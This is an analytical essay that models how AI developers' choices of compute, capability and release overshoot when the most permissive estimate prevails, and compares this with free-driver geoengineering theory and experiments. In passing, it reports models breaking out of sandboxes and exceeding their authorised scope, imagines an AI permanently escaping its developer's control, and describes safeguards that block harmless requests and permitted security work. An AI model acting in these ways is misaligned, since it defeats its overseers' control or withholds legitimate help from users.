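# Scaling by degrees: how frontier AI developers' choices of compute, capability and release differ from a single decision to act or refrain

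## The single-decision model and what frontier developers choose instead

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful initiative to go ahead because only the most optimistic of several independent actors needs to favour it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) gave the idea a simple mathematical form and illustrated it with cases from bomb physics, gene drives and journalism. The idea also seems to apply to frontier developers, the companies able to train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. If one of them wrongly judges a dangerous system to be worth building, it can go ahead even if the others refrain.

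The 2016 model fits frontier developers imperfectly. Each actor in the model decides whether to act or refrain, whereas a developer mostly decides how much computing to use for training a system, how capable to make it, and how widely to offer it.

### How the yes-or-no model works

In the single-decision model, N actors can each undertake an initiative. Its value to everyone, V*, is the same whoever undertakes it, and is negative if the world would be better off without it. Nobody knows V*. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

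Now let V* be negative, so that the right decision is to refrain. A single actor gets this wrong when the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, that is, larger than −V*. The chance of that is 1 − F(−V*). For nothing to happen, all N actors must avoid the mistake, and since their errors are independent the chance of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. Hence

P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

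If an initiative has V* = −1 and actors' errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, then F(1) is about 0.841, and a lone actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^4, or just under 50%. With five, it is 58%. The other values below come from the same formula.

| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
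| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

Down each column, the chance climbs towards certainty as the number of actors grows. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in an endnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the earlier working paper, that this always happens unless errors have a maximum size and the initiative is so bad that no error could make it look good. Across each row, a mildly harmful initiative is much more likely to find a sponsor than a terrible one, although with twenty actors even the terrible one finds a sponsor more than a third of the time.

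Actors are as likely to underestimate an initiative's value as to overestimate it, but underestimates block good initiatives far less often than overestimates let bad ones through. If V* = +1, five actors miss the opportunity only if all five are too pessimistic, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

All the actors in this model want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are right on average. But the actor with the highest estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Real developers have further reasons to go ahead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as locked in a heated battle for business customers, with Anthropic days away from a stock market debut. Such commercial pressure can push a company towards a harmful decision even when it has estimated the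 harm correctly, but the curse would remain among companies under no such pressure.

### The winner's curse and a stricter private threshold

This effect is closely related to the winner's curse in auction theory. Several bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has probably paid too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that everyone else at the auction thought the item was not worth the final price.

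Experienced bidders respond by shading their bids, offering less to reflect what the item is probably worth *given that* theirs is the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues apply this reasoning to the unilateralist. An actor's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, which would mean that everyone else has seen less favourable evidence. The actor should therefore judge the initiative as though it already knew this. In practice, this means acting only when the estimate exceeds a threshold T, which is above zero and rises with the number of actors.

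To calculate T, they assume that true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each actor's evidence carries an independent normal error of the same variance. The best common threshold is then 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors and V* = −1, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a harmful act from 50% to about 9%. But it also means that an initiative worth +1 goes ahead only about 94% of the time, whereas naive actors would almost always have undertaken it.

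The figures depend on every actor knowing how many others there are, sharing the same starting beliefs, and trusting that the others apply the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues concede in another endnote that real actors are likely to have different starting beliefs, rely on overlapping information and be unsure how many others there are. The overlap probably matters a good deal for AI, because developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Shared errors reduce the effect of adding another developer, since the newcomer is less likely to be wrong in a new way. But they also mean that all the developers can be wrong together, and a threshold that each developer applies privately does not correct for this if it was designed for independent errors.

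When actors can talk to one another, the 2016 paper offers simpler remedies, such as pooling their evidence or holding a majority vote. In its calculations for five actors, the vote comes close to the best attainable result. Like the formula, all of these remedies concern a single yes-or-no decision.

### Where the all-or-nothing assumption fails

The single-decision model assumes that the initiative has only one possible size. It also assumes that further actors add nothing once somebody has acted. Bostrom and colleagues write that "it matters only whether at least one of them does so".

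Some of their examples satisfy both. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Four governments are thought to have known the mechanism before then, and all had kept it secret. Once the issue was on sale, a second magazine publishing the mechanism could have revealed very little more.

Their geoengineering example does not fit the yes-or-no model. In it, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost 1°. But one nation may want 0.3° of cooling and another 2°, and a government that rejects the larger programme may still want the smaller. The second assumption also fails, because a second nation's aerosols would add to the first's. Armstrong, retelling the example, observes that any country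 could cheaply pump "enough sulphates" into the stratosphere, but how much is enough depends on how much cooling the country wants, which the model leaves out.

A third case from the paper falls somewhere between. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. He thought he was choosing a small amount, but the rabbits bred until they were among the country's worst agricultural pests, so the size of the first shipment mattered very little. A choice can therefore look like one of degree to the person making it and still have consequences that are nearly all or nothing. This could also be true of AI, since nobody knows at what capability, if any, severe harm becomes possible.

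### Compute, capability and release as amounts

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the model performs well on its training data and tasks. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, which depends on how many chips the developer uses (mostly GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once), how fast they are and how long they run. Capability is what the trained model can do, which developers usually express as the share of test tasks it completes. Release covers who may use the model, for which purposes and with which safeguards. The *level* a developer chooses is how far it goes on compute, capability or release.

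OpenAI's Astra models show all three. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model came from OpenAI's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. Nothing about the technology requires that exact number. OpenAI could have used half as many chips, or run them for half as long, and still produced a model, though presumably a weaker one.

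GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared in November, shows how capability can increase by degrees. OpenAI tested how often each model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine to run code of its own choosing on the target. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. These are the company's own tests and cover one narrow skill, but they measure a difference that OpenAI's official risk categories don't show. Its safety framework sorts models by thresholds such as High and Critical, and both models count as Critical in cybersecurity, the top category, despite the gap of 22 percentage points. A model rated Critical can still fail at difficult tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in a separate evaluation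 by the security firm Irregular.

OpenAI also released its models by degrees. 9to5Google reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to "a limited set of organizations" and that paying ChatGPT users would get it in the following days. Subscribers to several plans had the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra from the first day, but OpenAI tightened the default limits on high-risk requests. Infobae reports that the company accepts that these limits hamper some legitimate security research, and that the new model is less useful than its predecessor even for cybersecurity work that the rules permit.

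A developer chooses inputs, such as the number of chips, and then measures the capability that results. But it has some control over the result. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic deliberately limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says performance in those skills stayed roughly level with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, while related skills such as agentic coding were unaffected. If that is right, a developer can limit capability in one area while letting it rise in a related one.

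Anthropic sells this model in two versions, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, whereas organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic also chooses how strict the safeguards are. When it launched the first Fable in June 2026, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned them conservatively, so that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its immediate predecessor. The drop could come from looser safeguards or from a more accurate filter, and an outsider cannot tell which from the number of blocks alone. Anthropic maintains that the protection is as robust as before.

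### Decisions that remain close to yes or no

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest exception. A company that runs a model on its own servers can narrow access, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the company can do none of this to the copies, and whoever holds a copy can try to train the safeguards away. One publisher is enough to make the model available to everyone, and a second adds little. Publication is also practically irreversible, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible acts. *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb is a fair analogy, as is the publication of any training method that rivals could copy.

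Even so, the decision is binary only for a given model, and how capable a model a company is willing to publish is again a question of degree. The issue has not arisen lately for the most capable models, at least among the largest firms. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November 2026, none of which outsiders can download.

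Keeping the weights private does not make a release fully reversible, however. A competitor can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic claims that this happens illicitly on an industrial scale and can reproduce capabilities without the safeguards, though it also claims, according to Help Net Security, that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. To the extent that distillation succeeds, a company cannot take back the copied capabilities by withdrawing the model from its servers, just as it cannot take back published weights.

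A refusal to release can turn out to be a delay and a change in the terms of release, though it too can look binary at first. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its authorised scope as reliably as the company wanted. Less than two months later, as Bloomberg reported, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger safeguards.

### What a choice of degree leaves open

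When the choice is whether to act at all, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. When developers choose a level of compute, capability or release, the most *permissive* developer, the one willing to choose the highest level, sets the level for the whole industry if only the highest level matters. This may be the case for the first appearance of a dangerous capability. But the most permissive developer doesn't set the level if harm depends on what all the developers do together, or if it lacks the chips to go as far as it wants.

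It is also unclear which dimension "highest" refers to. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at exploiting software flaws but gave users less help with cybersecurity. A rival with a weaker model and looser limits would be more permissive about what users can do with its model but less permissive about how capable that model is.

Amounts can also grow in stages, with time between them to assess the results, which a single irrevocable act does not allow. Armstrong gives an example from drug discovery. A researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria, but the software also flags possible side effects. Many competing laboratories are screening molecules too, so the curse implies that the researcher should hesitate. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because a long series of later trials exists to catch such problems. An optimistic first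 step does little damage if a later stage can correct it. But Armstrong counts future AI among the areas where society has built few such protections and where the curse therefore applies most strongly. Whether AI development can proceed like a drug trial depends on what developers learn at one level about the dangers of the next before they reach it.

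## How the highest estimate sets a level when the choice is one of degree

Suppose that developers learn nothing between one level and the next. Each decides once how far to go, all decide at the same time, and the highest choice sets the level for everyone. This is the closest equivalent of the single-decision model for a choice of degree, and it is simple enough to work out in full. The calculation combines the assumptions of Bostrom and colleagues with standard results about the largest of several random numbers. It is an illustration and does not estimate how far any real developer will go.

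A published model with a similar structure comes from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, who study two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology. There too, the capability that matters is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. But both firms know exactly where danger begins, and they pass that point, if they do, for the sake of profit. In the illustration every developer wants what is best for everyone, and only errors of estimation push the level too high. (Developers may also want different levels, which is a separate problem.)

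### From separate estimates to one level

Let x* be the level that would be best for everyone, on some scale of capability, compute or release. None of the N developers knows x*, but each has an estimate equal to x* plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about two thirds of estimates fall within σ of x*. Each developer then chooses the level equal to its own estimate.

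For example, let x* be 100 and σ be 10, and let three developers have estimates of 94, 103 and 112. The level reached is 112, although the average estimate is 103. Two of the three developers would have stopped sooner, but their restraint does not lower the level.

With two developers, the average overshoot (the distance by which the level reached exceeds x*) is 0.56σ. The higher of two estimates equals their midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint is x* on average, so the average overshoot is half the average gap. The average gap is 2σ/√π, or 1.128σ, a value that also appears in the geometry paper *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011).

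For larger groups, the expected overshoot can also be calculated from the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. Errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so on average the highest estimate is as far above x* as the lowest is below it, and the expected overshoot is half the expected gap. The paper's values for the expected gap are 1.692σ with three draws and 2.325σ with five, so the expected overshoot is 0.85σ with three developers and 1.16σ with five. With ten developers, the overshoot is 1.54σ.

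The whole range of possible outcomes follows from the argument behind the yes-or-no formula. If F(y) is the chance that a single estimate is below some value y, the chance that all N of them are, and hence that the level is too, is F(y)^N. As Grossmann shows in a short derivation, differentiating this gives the probability density of the highest estimate:

N · f(y) · F(y)^(N−1)

Here f(y) is the density of a single estimate. Multiplying the expression by y and integrating gives the average level reached. *orderStatMoments* (Wu and Tong, 2026) presents software that computes such averages for an estimate of any rank, including the median, and for many distributions besides the normal.

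The overshoot grows without limit as developers are added, but slowly. Going from one developer to two adds 0.56σ, while going from five to ten adds only 0.38σ. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that puts the overshoot at about 2.5σ for a hundred developers. The quality of the estimates therefore matters more than the number of developers, at least once there are several. Doubling σ doubles the overshoot, whereas doubling the number of developers from five to ten raises it by about a third.

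The result also depends on the scale used to measure compute. It is natural to compare amounts of training compute as multiples, so suppose each unit is a tenfold increase and σ is 0.5, meaning a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about three. With five developers, the highest estimate would then overshoot by 0.58 units on average, putting it at nearly four times the best amount of compute. Errors that are normal on this scale are not normal when measured in plain operations, so the calculation would come out differently there.

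### Expected loss, and why two developers do no worse than one

We define the loss as the squared distance between the level reached and x*. Doubling the error therefore quadruples the loss, and stopping short of x* produces the same loss as overshooting it by the same amount.

The expected loss is the average squared overshoot, which equals the variance plus the square of the average overshoot. A lone developer has an average overshoot of zero and a variance of σ², so its expected loss is σ². With five developers, the variance of the highest estimate falls to 0.45σ², but the square of the average overshoot adds 1.35σ², so the expected loss rises to 1.80σ².

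| Developers | Chance that the level exceeds x* | Expected overshoot | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | σ² |
| 2 | 75% | 0.56σ | σ² |
| 3 | 88% | 0.85σ | 1.28σ² |
| 5 | 97% | 1.16σ | 1.80σ² |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.54σ | 2.71σ² |

Two developers do no worse on average than one, even though they overshoot three times out of four. A second developer can only raise the level, which sometimes makes an overshoot worse but sometimes makes up for a first developer who would have stopped too early. With two developers, these effects cancel exactly. The squares of their two errors add up to 2σ² on average. Because the errors are symmetric, the higher and lower errors each contribute σ² to that total, so the higher choice has the same expected loss as one developer's choice.

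This holds for any loss, squared or not, that treats overshooting and undershooting alike. It doesn't hold when a third developer is added, because two developers have already raised the level above x* in most cases, which leaves fewer cases where a third could correct a level that is too low.

It also fails if overshooting does more harm than undershooting, which seems likely for dangerous capabilities. A developer that stops too early can usually go further later, while some kinds of harm are permanent. Overshooting accounts for half of the expected loss with one developer and 91% with two. So if each overshoot does three times as much harm as an undershoot of the same size, the expected loss is 2.0σ² with one developer, 2.8σ² with two and 5.4σ² with five. If undershooting were the more harmful mistake, as it might be for a medicine that many patients are waiting for, two independent developers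 would be better than one.

### How this differs from the yes-or-no case

In the single-decision model, an actor goes ahead whether its estimate is slightly above zero or wildly optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues note that the highest estimate is expected to be too high by a larger amount in a larger group, but in their model this affects the outcome only by making it more likely that someone's estimate is above zero. When developers choose a level, the size of the largest error directly affects the level reached.

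The models also differ when an initiative is good. Additional actors then do almost no harm in the single-decision model, but they still increase the overshoot when the choice is one of degree. However beneficial it would be to scale up to x*, five developers will exceed it by 1.16σ on average, and six by slightly more.

An overshoot can still be better than a complete halt, whose loss under the same rule is the squared distance between the present level and x*. Five uncoordinated developers have an expected loss of 1.80σ², so they do better than a halt whenever x* is more than about 1.34σ above the present level. If x* is only 0.5σ above it, a halt would be far better. Someone who asks only whether AI scaling should continue could answer yes in the first case and still overlook most of the avoidable loss.

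### Lowering every choice

A cautious actor facing a yes-or-no choice acts only if its estimate exceeds a stricter threshold, and the equivalent for a choice of degree is to choose a level below one's estimate of the best one. If all five developers lower their choices by 1.16σ, the highest choice is right on average, and the remaining loss comes only from its variance. Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.67σ for the highest of five estimates, so the expected loss is about 0.45σ². This is a quarter of the loss without the correction, and less than half that of a lone developer. Once everyone has corrected for the bias, having five estimates is an advantage, because the highest of five varies less than a single estimate.

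This can be compared with other rules Bostrom and colleagues discuss. Under one of them, which they expect nobody to adopt, the tallest person able to undertake an initiative decides alone. That rule is easy to adapt to choices of level.

| Rule for five developers | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Each goes to its own estimate, and the highest prevails | 1.80σ² |
| One developer, chosen for an irrelevant reason, decides for all | 1.00σ² |
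| All lower their choices by 1.16σ, and the highest prevails | 0.45σ² |
| All adopt the median estimate | 0.29σ² |
| All adopt the average estimate | 0.20σ² |

The last two rules give the best results, but they require developers to reveal their estimates and then abide by the group's figure. A developer can lower its own choice without communicating with the others when it decides. The right reduction also doesn't depend on the value of x*, whereas the stricter thresholds in the 2016 paper assumed a particular distribution of values for the initiatives that might come up.

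This correction requires everyone to know N and σ. If five developers believe there are two, each subtracts 0.56σ, and the expected loss is 0.81σ². Mistakes about σ are probably more common, since nobody has a record of past estimates of x* to check against. If the developers think σ is twice its true value, they subtract 2.33σ and stop too early on average. The expected loss is then 1.80σ², the same as if they had subtracted nothing.

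The correction also requires the developers' errors to be independent. If half the variance of each developer's error comes from a mistake they all share, the overshoot without any correction falls to 0.82σ. A reduction of 1.16σ is then slightly too large and leaves a loss of 0.84σ². Even the ideal reduction leaves a loss of 0.72σ², because it does not correct the shared mistake.

The remedy also works less well unless everyone complies. If four developers lower their choices by 1.16σ and the fifth acts on its own unadjusted estimate, the average overshoot is 0.42σ and the expected loss is 0.73σ². That is worse than the 0.45σ² expected when all five comply, but still much better than no restraint. This assumes the fifth developer is no more optimistic than the rest. A company that refuses to hold back because it is unusually keen to scale would do more damage.

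A well-meaning developer might not need persuading. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that altruists who simply act on their own estimates are irrational, because they overlook the reason for a stricter threshold, which is what the others' inaction would reveal. In the essay's yes-or-no setting, where each actor has only a good or a bad impression of the initiative, this argument risks becoming circular. If everyone reasons that they should stay silent, their silence reveals nothing, and each actor should go back to trusting its own impression. In the essay's main solution, actors with a good impression go ahead only some of the time, at random. As the group grows, the chance of a harmful act then settles at a fixed value, whereas among naive actors it would rise to certainty.

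With levels, this reasoning reaches a stable answer. If everyone subtracts the same amount, the developer with the highest estimate still makes the highest choice. A developer's choice therefore matters only when its own error is the largest of the five, and the largest error is 1.16σ on average. Subtracting 1.16σ is the best response to the others doing the same, provided that the developers have no other evidence about where x* lies. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no choices. If identical altruists all follow the best rule that they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

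*Rational Unilateralists* cites work by Hendricks and colleagues (2003) in which firms bidding in federal auctions corrected for the winner's curse impressively well. But a firm that overpays at an auction soon finds out and bears the loss itself. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same bias within a single organisation. If an organisation compares three options that are all worth exactly zero and picks the one with the highest estimate, it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85σ, which is also the overshoot with three developers. An AI company that chooses the most promising of several internal forecasts could therefore overestimate the best level even if it had no rivals.

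### When harm begins at a cliff

In the model so far, loss grows smoothly with distance from x*. Harm from AI might instead begin abruptly at a danger threshold, an unknown level beyond which severe harm becomes possible or certain. In the extreme case, no harm occurs below the threshold and all of it occurs as soon as anyone crosses it, so how far a developer goes past the threshold no longer matters.

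If the threshold is a distance d above x*, then

P(someone crosses) = 1 − F(d)^N

where F is now the distribution of a single error. This is the yes-or-no formula, with the distance to the threshold in place of the initiative's negative value. If the threshold is one σ above x*, the chance of crossing it is 16% with one developer and 58% with five, the same as for an initiative with V* = −1.

These figures assume a margin of one σ between the best level and the cliff, which may be too large. If the benefits of AI keep rising up to the cliff, the best level is just below it. A lone developer would then cross it half the time, and at least one of five developers would cross it 97% of the time.

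Lowering every choice helps here too. With the one-σ margin, a reduction of 1.16σ cuts the chance that any of five developers crosses from 58% to 7%. But a single holdout raises that chance to 21%, about three times as high. When loss grew smoothly, the same holdout raised the loss by about 60%. Universal compliance therefore matters more near a cliff, where the restraint of the other four does not reduce the loss if the fifth crosses.

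Few harms are likely to be this abrupt, and Fudenberg and Koh's model also allows risk to rise more gradually. It sets the risk of disaster per unit of time at zero while capability is at or below a safety threshold. Above the threshold, the risk can jump immediately to a positive value and then grow as capability rises further. The risk curve looks like a cliff when the jump is large and later growth is small, and like a gradual slope when there is no jump.

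In their model, the distance past the threshold matters even when the risk is a pure jump, because the danger lasts as long as capability stays above the threshold. The threshold rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Two firms that stop after passing it must wait for it to rise to their level, and the further they have gone, the longer they wait. If the risk is 5% a year whatever the distance, an excess that takes two years to close carries a total risk of about 10%, and one that takes four years carries about 18%.

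The yes-or-no model is therefore adequate when the first crossing causes nearly all of the harm at once, or at least irreversibly, as Thomas Austin's release of rabbits came close to doing. It is a poor guide when harm grows with the level reached or the time spent there, as it would with too much sulphate in the stratosphere. An AI system that permanently escaped its developer's control would probably resemble the rabbits. The help that a more capable AI model gives to criminals looks more like the sulphate, because a model that succeeds in half of its attempts to break into a browser is worse than one that succeeds in a third, and the danger doesn't begin at either figure.

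## Free drivers: theory and experiments on levels set by one actor

In the calculation above, every developer wants the same level, x*, and they disagree only because their estimates contain errors. But developers may want different levels, and sharing information would not end that disagreement. The level can then be too high for most of them even if nobody has made a mistake.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, analysed this problem for solar geoengineering, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as a yes-or-no choice. Cutting greenhouse-gas emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to leave it to others, which economists call free riding. Spraying sulphates into the stratosphere is cheap enough for a medium-sized economy to afford alone. Weitzman cites a rough estimate of eight billion dollars a year to offset the warming projected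 for this century. The country that wants the most cooling is then a *free driver*, an actor who can cheaply impose its preferred level on everyone.

### From a verdict to a level

Weitzman starts with a yes-or-no choice, a jury's verdict. The jury can err by convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one, and most people consider the wrongful conviction worse. He gives wrongful conviction a weight of λ and wrongful acquittal a weight of 1 − λ. With λ = 3/4, a wrongful conviction counts three times as much as a wrongful acquittal.

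He then replaces the verdict with an amount. Let x be the level a party prefers and y the level reached. The party's loss is

λ(y − x) if y is above x

(1 − λ)(x − y) if y is below x

Every party has the same λ, which Weitzman takes to be above 1/2 because too much geoengineering is probably more dangerous than too little. The parties differ only in x.

If acting is free and nobody can undo what others have done, the level rises to the highest that any party wants. The party that wants this level is the free driver. Everyone else ends up with too much and incurs the heavier penalty on the excess.

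When y rises slightly, each party that already has as much as it wants loses λ per unit of increase, and each party that wants more gains 1 − λ. If F is the share of parties that have enough, the increase benefits the group as long as λF < (1 − λ)(1 − F), which simplifies to F < 1 − λ. The best level for the group is therefore the one at which a share 1 − λ of the parties have enough. With λ = 3/4, that share is a quarter.

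For example, let five parties prefer levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with λ = 3/4.

| Level reached | Loss from too much | Loss from too little | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 0 | 7.50 |

The free driver sets the group's level at 5, where the total loss is 7.5. The best level is 2, with a loss of 2.25. Here the free driver's choice is twice as bad as doing nothing, but this comparison depends on λ. If too much and too little were equally bad, the total loss would be 5 at the free driver's level and 7.5 at zero.

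Correcting for the winner's curse does not help here, because Weitzman's free driver has made no estimation error. It gets exactly the level it wants, so its own loss is zero.

### A vote that reaches the best level

Weitzman's solution is a vote in which raising the level requires a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires only 1 − λ. He proves that the levels that no such vote would change are exactly those that minimise the total loss.

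In the example, raising the level takes three quarters of the votes and lowering it takes one quarter. Four of the five parties would support a move from 1 to 2, so it passes. Only three (60%) would support a move from 2 to 3, so it fails. Two parties can bring the level down from 3 to 2, but the party that prefers 1 has only 20% of the votes and cannot lower it further alone, so the group stays at 2.

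The outcome of the vote does not depend on how extreme the free driver's preference is. If the party that prefers 5 wanted 50, the vote would still produce 2, but without a vote the level would be 50. That party also gains nothing by pretending to want 50. Weitzman notes that his rule belongs to a known family of voting rules in which neither individuals nor groups can benefit by misstating their preferences.

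The proof relies heavily on every party having the same λ, and Weitzman admits he has no strong justification for this. Suppose the party preferring 5 is a country facing disastrous floods, and it loses 2.5 instead of 0.25 for each unit of missing cooling. The vote still produces 2, because votes don't measure how much a party cares. But the total loss at 2 is now 9, compared with 7.5 at the free driver's level and 7 at the new best level of 4.

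It is also unclear why a free driver would agree to the vote. In the original example, moving from 5 to 2 leaves it 0.75 worse off and the other four parties 6 better off in total, so they could easily compensate it. Weitzman's scheme has no such payments, which he considers an advantage because countries need not first argue about who pays what. He concedes that he has no good answer to why countries would accept limits on their sovereignty, and calls his proposal almost surely naive.

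### Geoengineering in the laboratory

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, tested whether people behave as free drivers. They recruited 192 students at the University of Wyoming, put them in groups of three and gave them instructions that did not mention the climate. In each group, one player preferred a level of 2, another 6 and another 10, and everyone knew this. Players lost 10 tokens for each unit between the group's level and their own preferred level, and paid 4 tokens for each unit they contributed. Each student played 20 rounds, with new partners and a newly assigned role each time, and the researchers paid out one round chosen at random.

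Too much and too little cost the same in this game, so the best joint level is the middle one, 6. But the player who prefers 10 gains 10 tokens from each extra unit and pays only 4, so theory predicts that this player will contribute 10 and the others nothing. If each player starts with 150 tokens, the payoff formula leaves the group with 346 tokens at a level of 6 and 290 at a level of 10. (The paper's own table lists 320 for the latter, which does not follow from its formula.)

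In most versions of the game, the group's level was the sum of the three contributions. In another version, it equalled the highest single contribution, a rule called *best-shot aggregation*. This rule resembles the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability, because a second, weaker model does not raise the level.

| Average contribution of the player who prefers | 2 | 6 | 10 | Level reached |
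| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions add up, equal starting tokens | 1.21 | 2.41 | 6.40 | 10.01 |
| Contributions add up, unequal starting tokens | 0.47 | 1.89 | 6.79 | 9.15 |
| Best shot, equal starting tokens | 2.62 | 3.76 | 9.11 | 9.48 |

The groups came close to the predicted level of 10 in all three versions, far above the best level of 6. But when contributions added up and players had equal tokens, the supposed free driver, who preferred a total of 10, contributed only 6.40. The other two players together contributed 3.62 on average, so the free driver needed to add just 6.38 to reach 10.

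Under best-shot aggregation, only the highest contribution counts, so a free driver who wants a level of 10 must contribute 10 unless another player has already done so. Free drivers' average contribution accordingly rose to 9.11. The level reached was slightly higher, at 9.48, because someone else made the highest contribution in 39 of the 260 groups. The lower contributions, about six units per group, had no effect on the level but cost as much as producing the best joint level would have.

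The other two players' contributions are harder to explain. A player who preferred 2 could expect the level to be far above 2 already, so contributing was likely to use up tokens and make the outcome worse. Some students may have contributed out of confusion, since they changed roles every round. Inequality in starting tokens reduced these contributions and therefore the level, though theory predicts no difference.

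In theory, it makes no difference whether contributions add up or only the highest counts (the best-shot rule), as long as a single actor contributes everything. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, use the best-shot rule and say that adding up contributions would give the same results. Among the Wyoming students, the choice of rule changed the average level by only half a unit, but it greatly affected who contributed and how much they wasted.

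An earlier experiment in Bologna matched the theory more closely on which players supply the geoengineering. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) had 144 students play in teams of two, whose members could discuss each choice by chat. Each team kept the same preferred level throughout. Teams played first against one other team and then in groups of six, in which two teams preferred a level of 2, two preferred 6 and two preferred 10.

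When the six teams could only add to the level, it averaged 9.8, close to the predicted 10. The groups earned 82% of the maximum possible total. Teams that preferred 10 made 86% of the contributions, compared with 64% in Wyoming, and split those contributions exactly evenly in 37% of cases. They earned about 65% more than teams that preferred 2. Cherry and colleagues suggest that discussion and stable groups may explain why the Bologna students followed their roles more closely. Both experiments support the prediction about the level, at least for small groups whose members know one another's preferences.

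### When others can push back

Weitzman assumes that a party wanting less geoengineering can do nothing. McEvoy and colleagues point out that other countries can change how much the free driver wants. In their model, each country's preferred level is a fixed share of the gap between the best possible emissions cuts and the actual cuts. If the free driver's share is one half, narrowing the gap from 20 units to 12 lowers its preferred level from 10 to 6. Countries that fear a free driver therefore have an extra reason to cut emissions. The effect can be strong enough to prevent geoengineering altogether, though the stable international agreements in this model improve the overall outcome only slightly.

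Countries might also cancel the cooling, for example by releasing a warming gas. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018), in *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, find that the free-driver outcome then becomes unstable. The threat can lead countries to agree on a joint level of cooling, or on a moratorium under which nobody intervenes. If they fail to agree, one side cools the planet while the other warms it, which usually leaves both worse off. Which outcome occurs depends on how far apart their preferences are. Even a moratorium can be worse overall than letting the free driver decide, if climate damage is severe enough.

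Both laboratory experiments included a version with counteraction, in which players could make negative contributions. In a Wyoming group where each player has 150 tokens, for example, contributions can range from −15 to 15. The player who prefers a level of 10 has a reason to contribute the full 15, since the player who prefers 2 will cancel it with −15. The remaining player then contributes 6 and gets the level it wants. That level is also best for the group as a whole, but the group has used 36 units of effort to reach it when 6 would have been enough.

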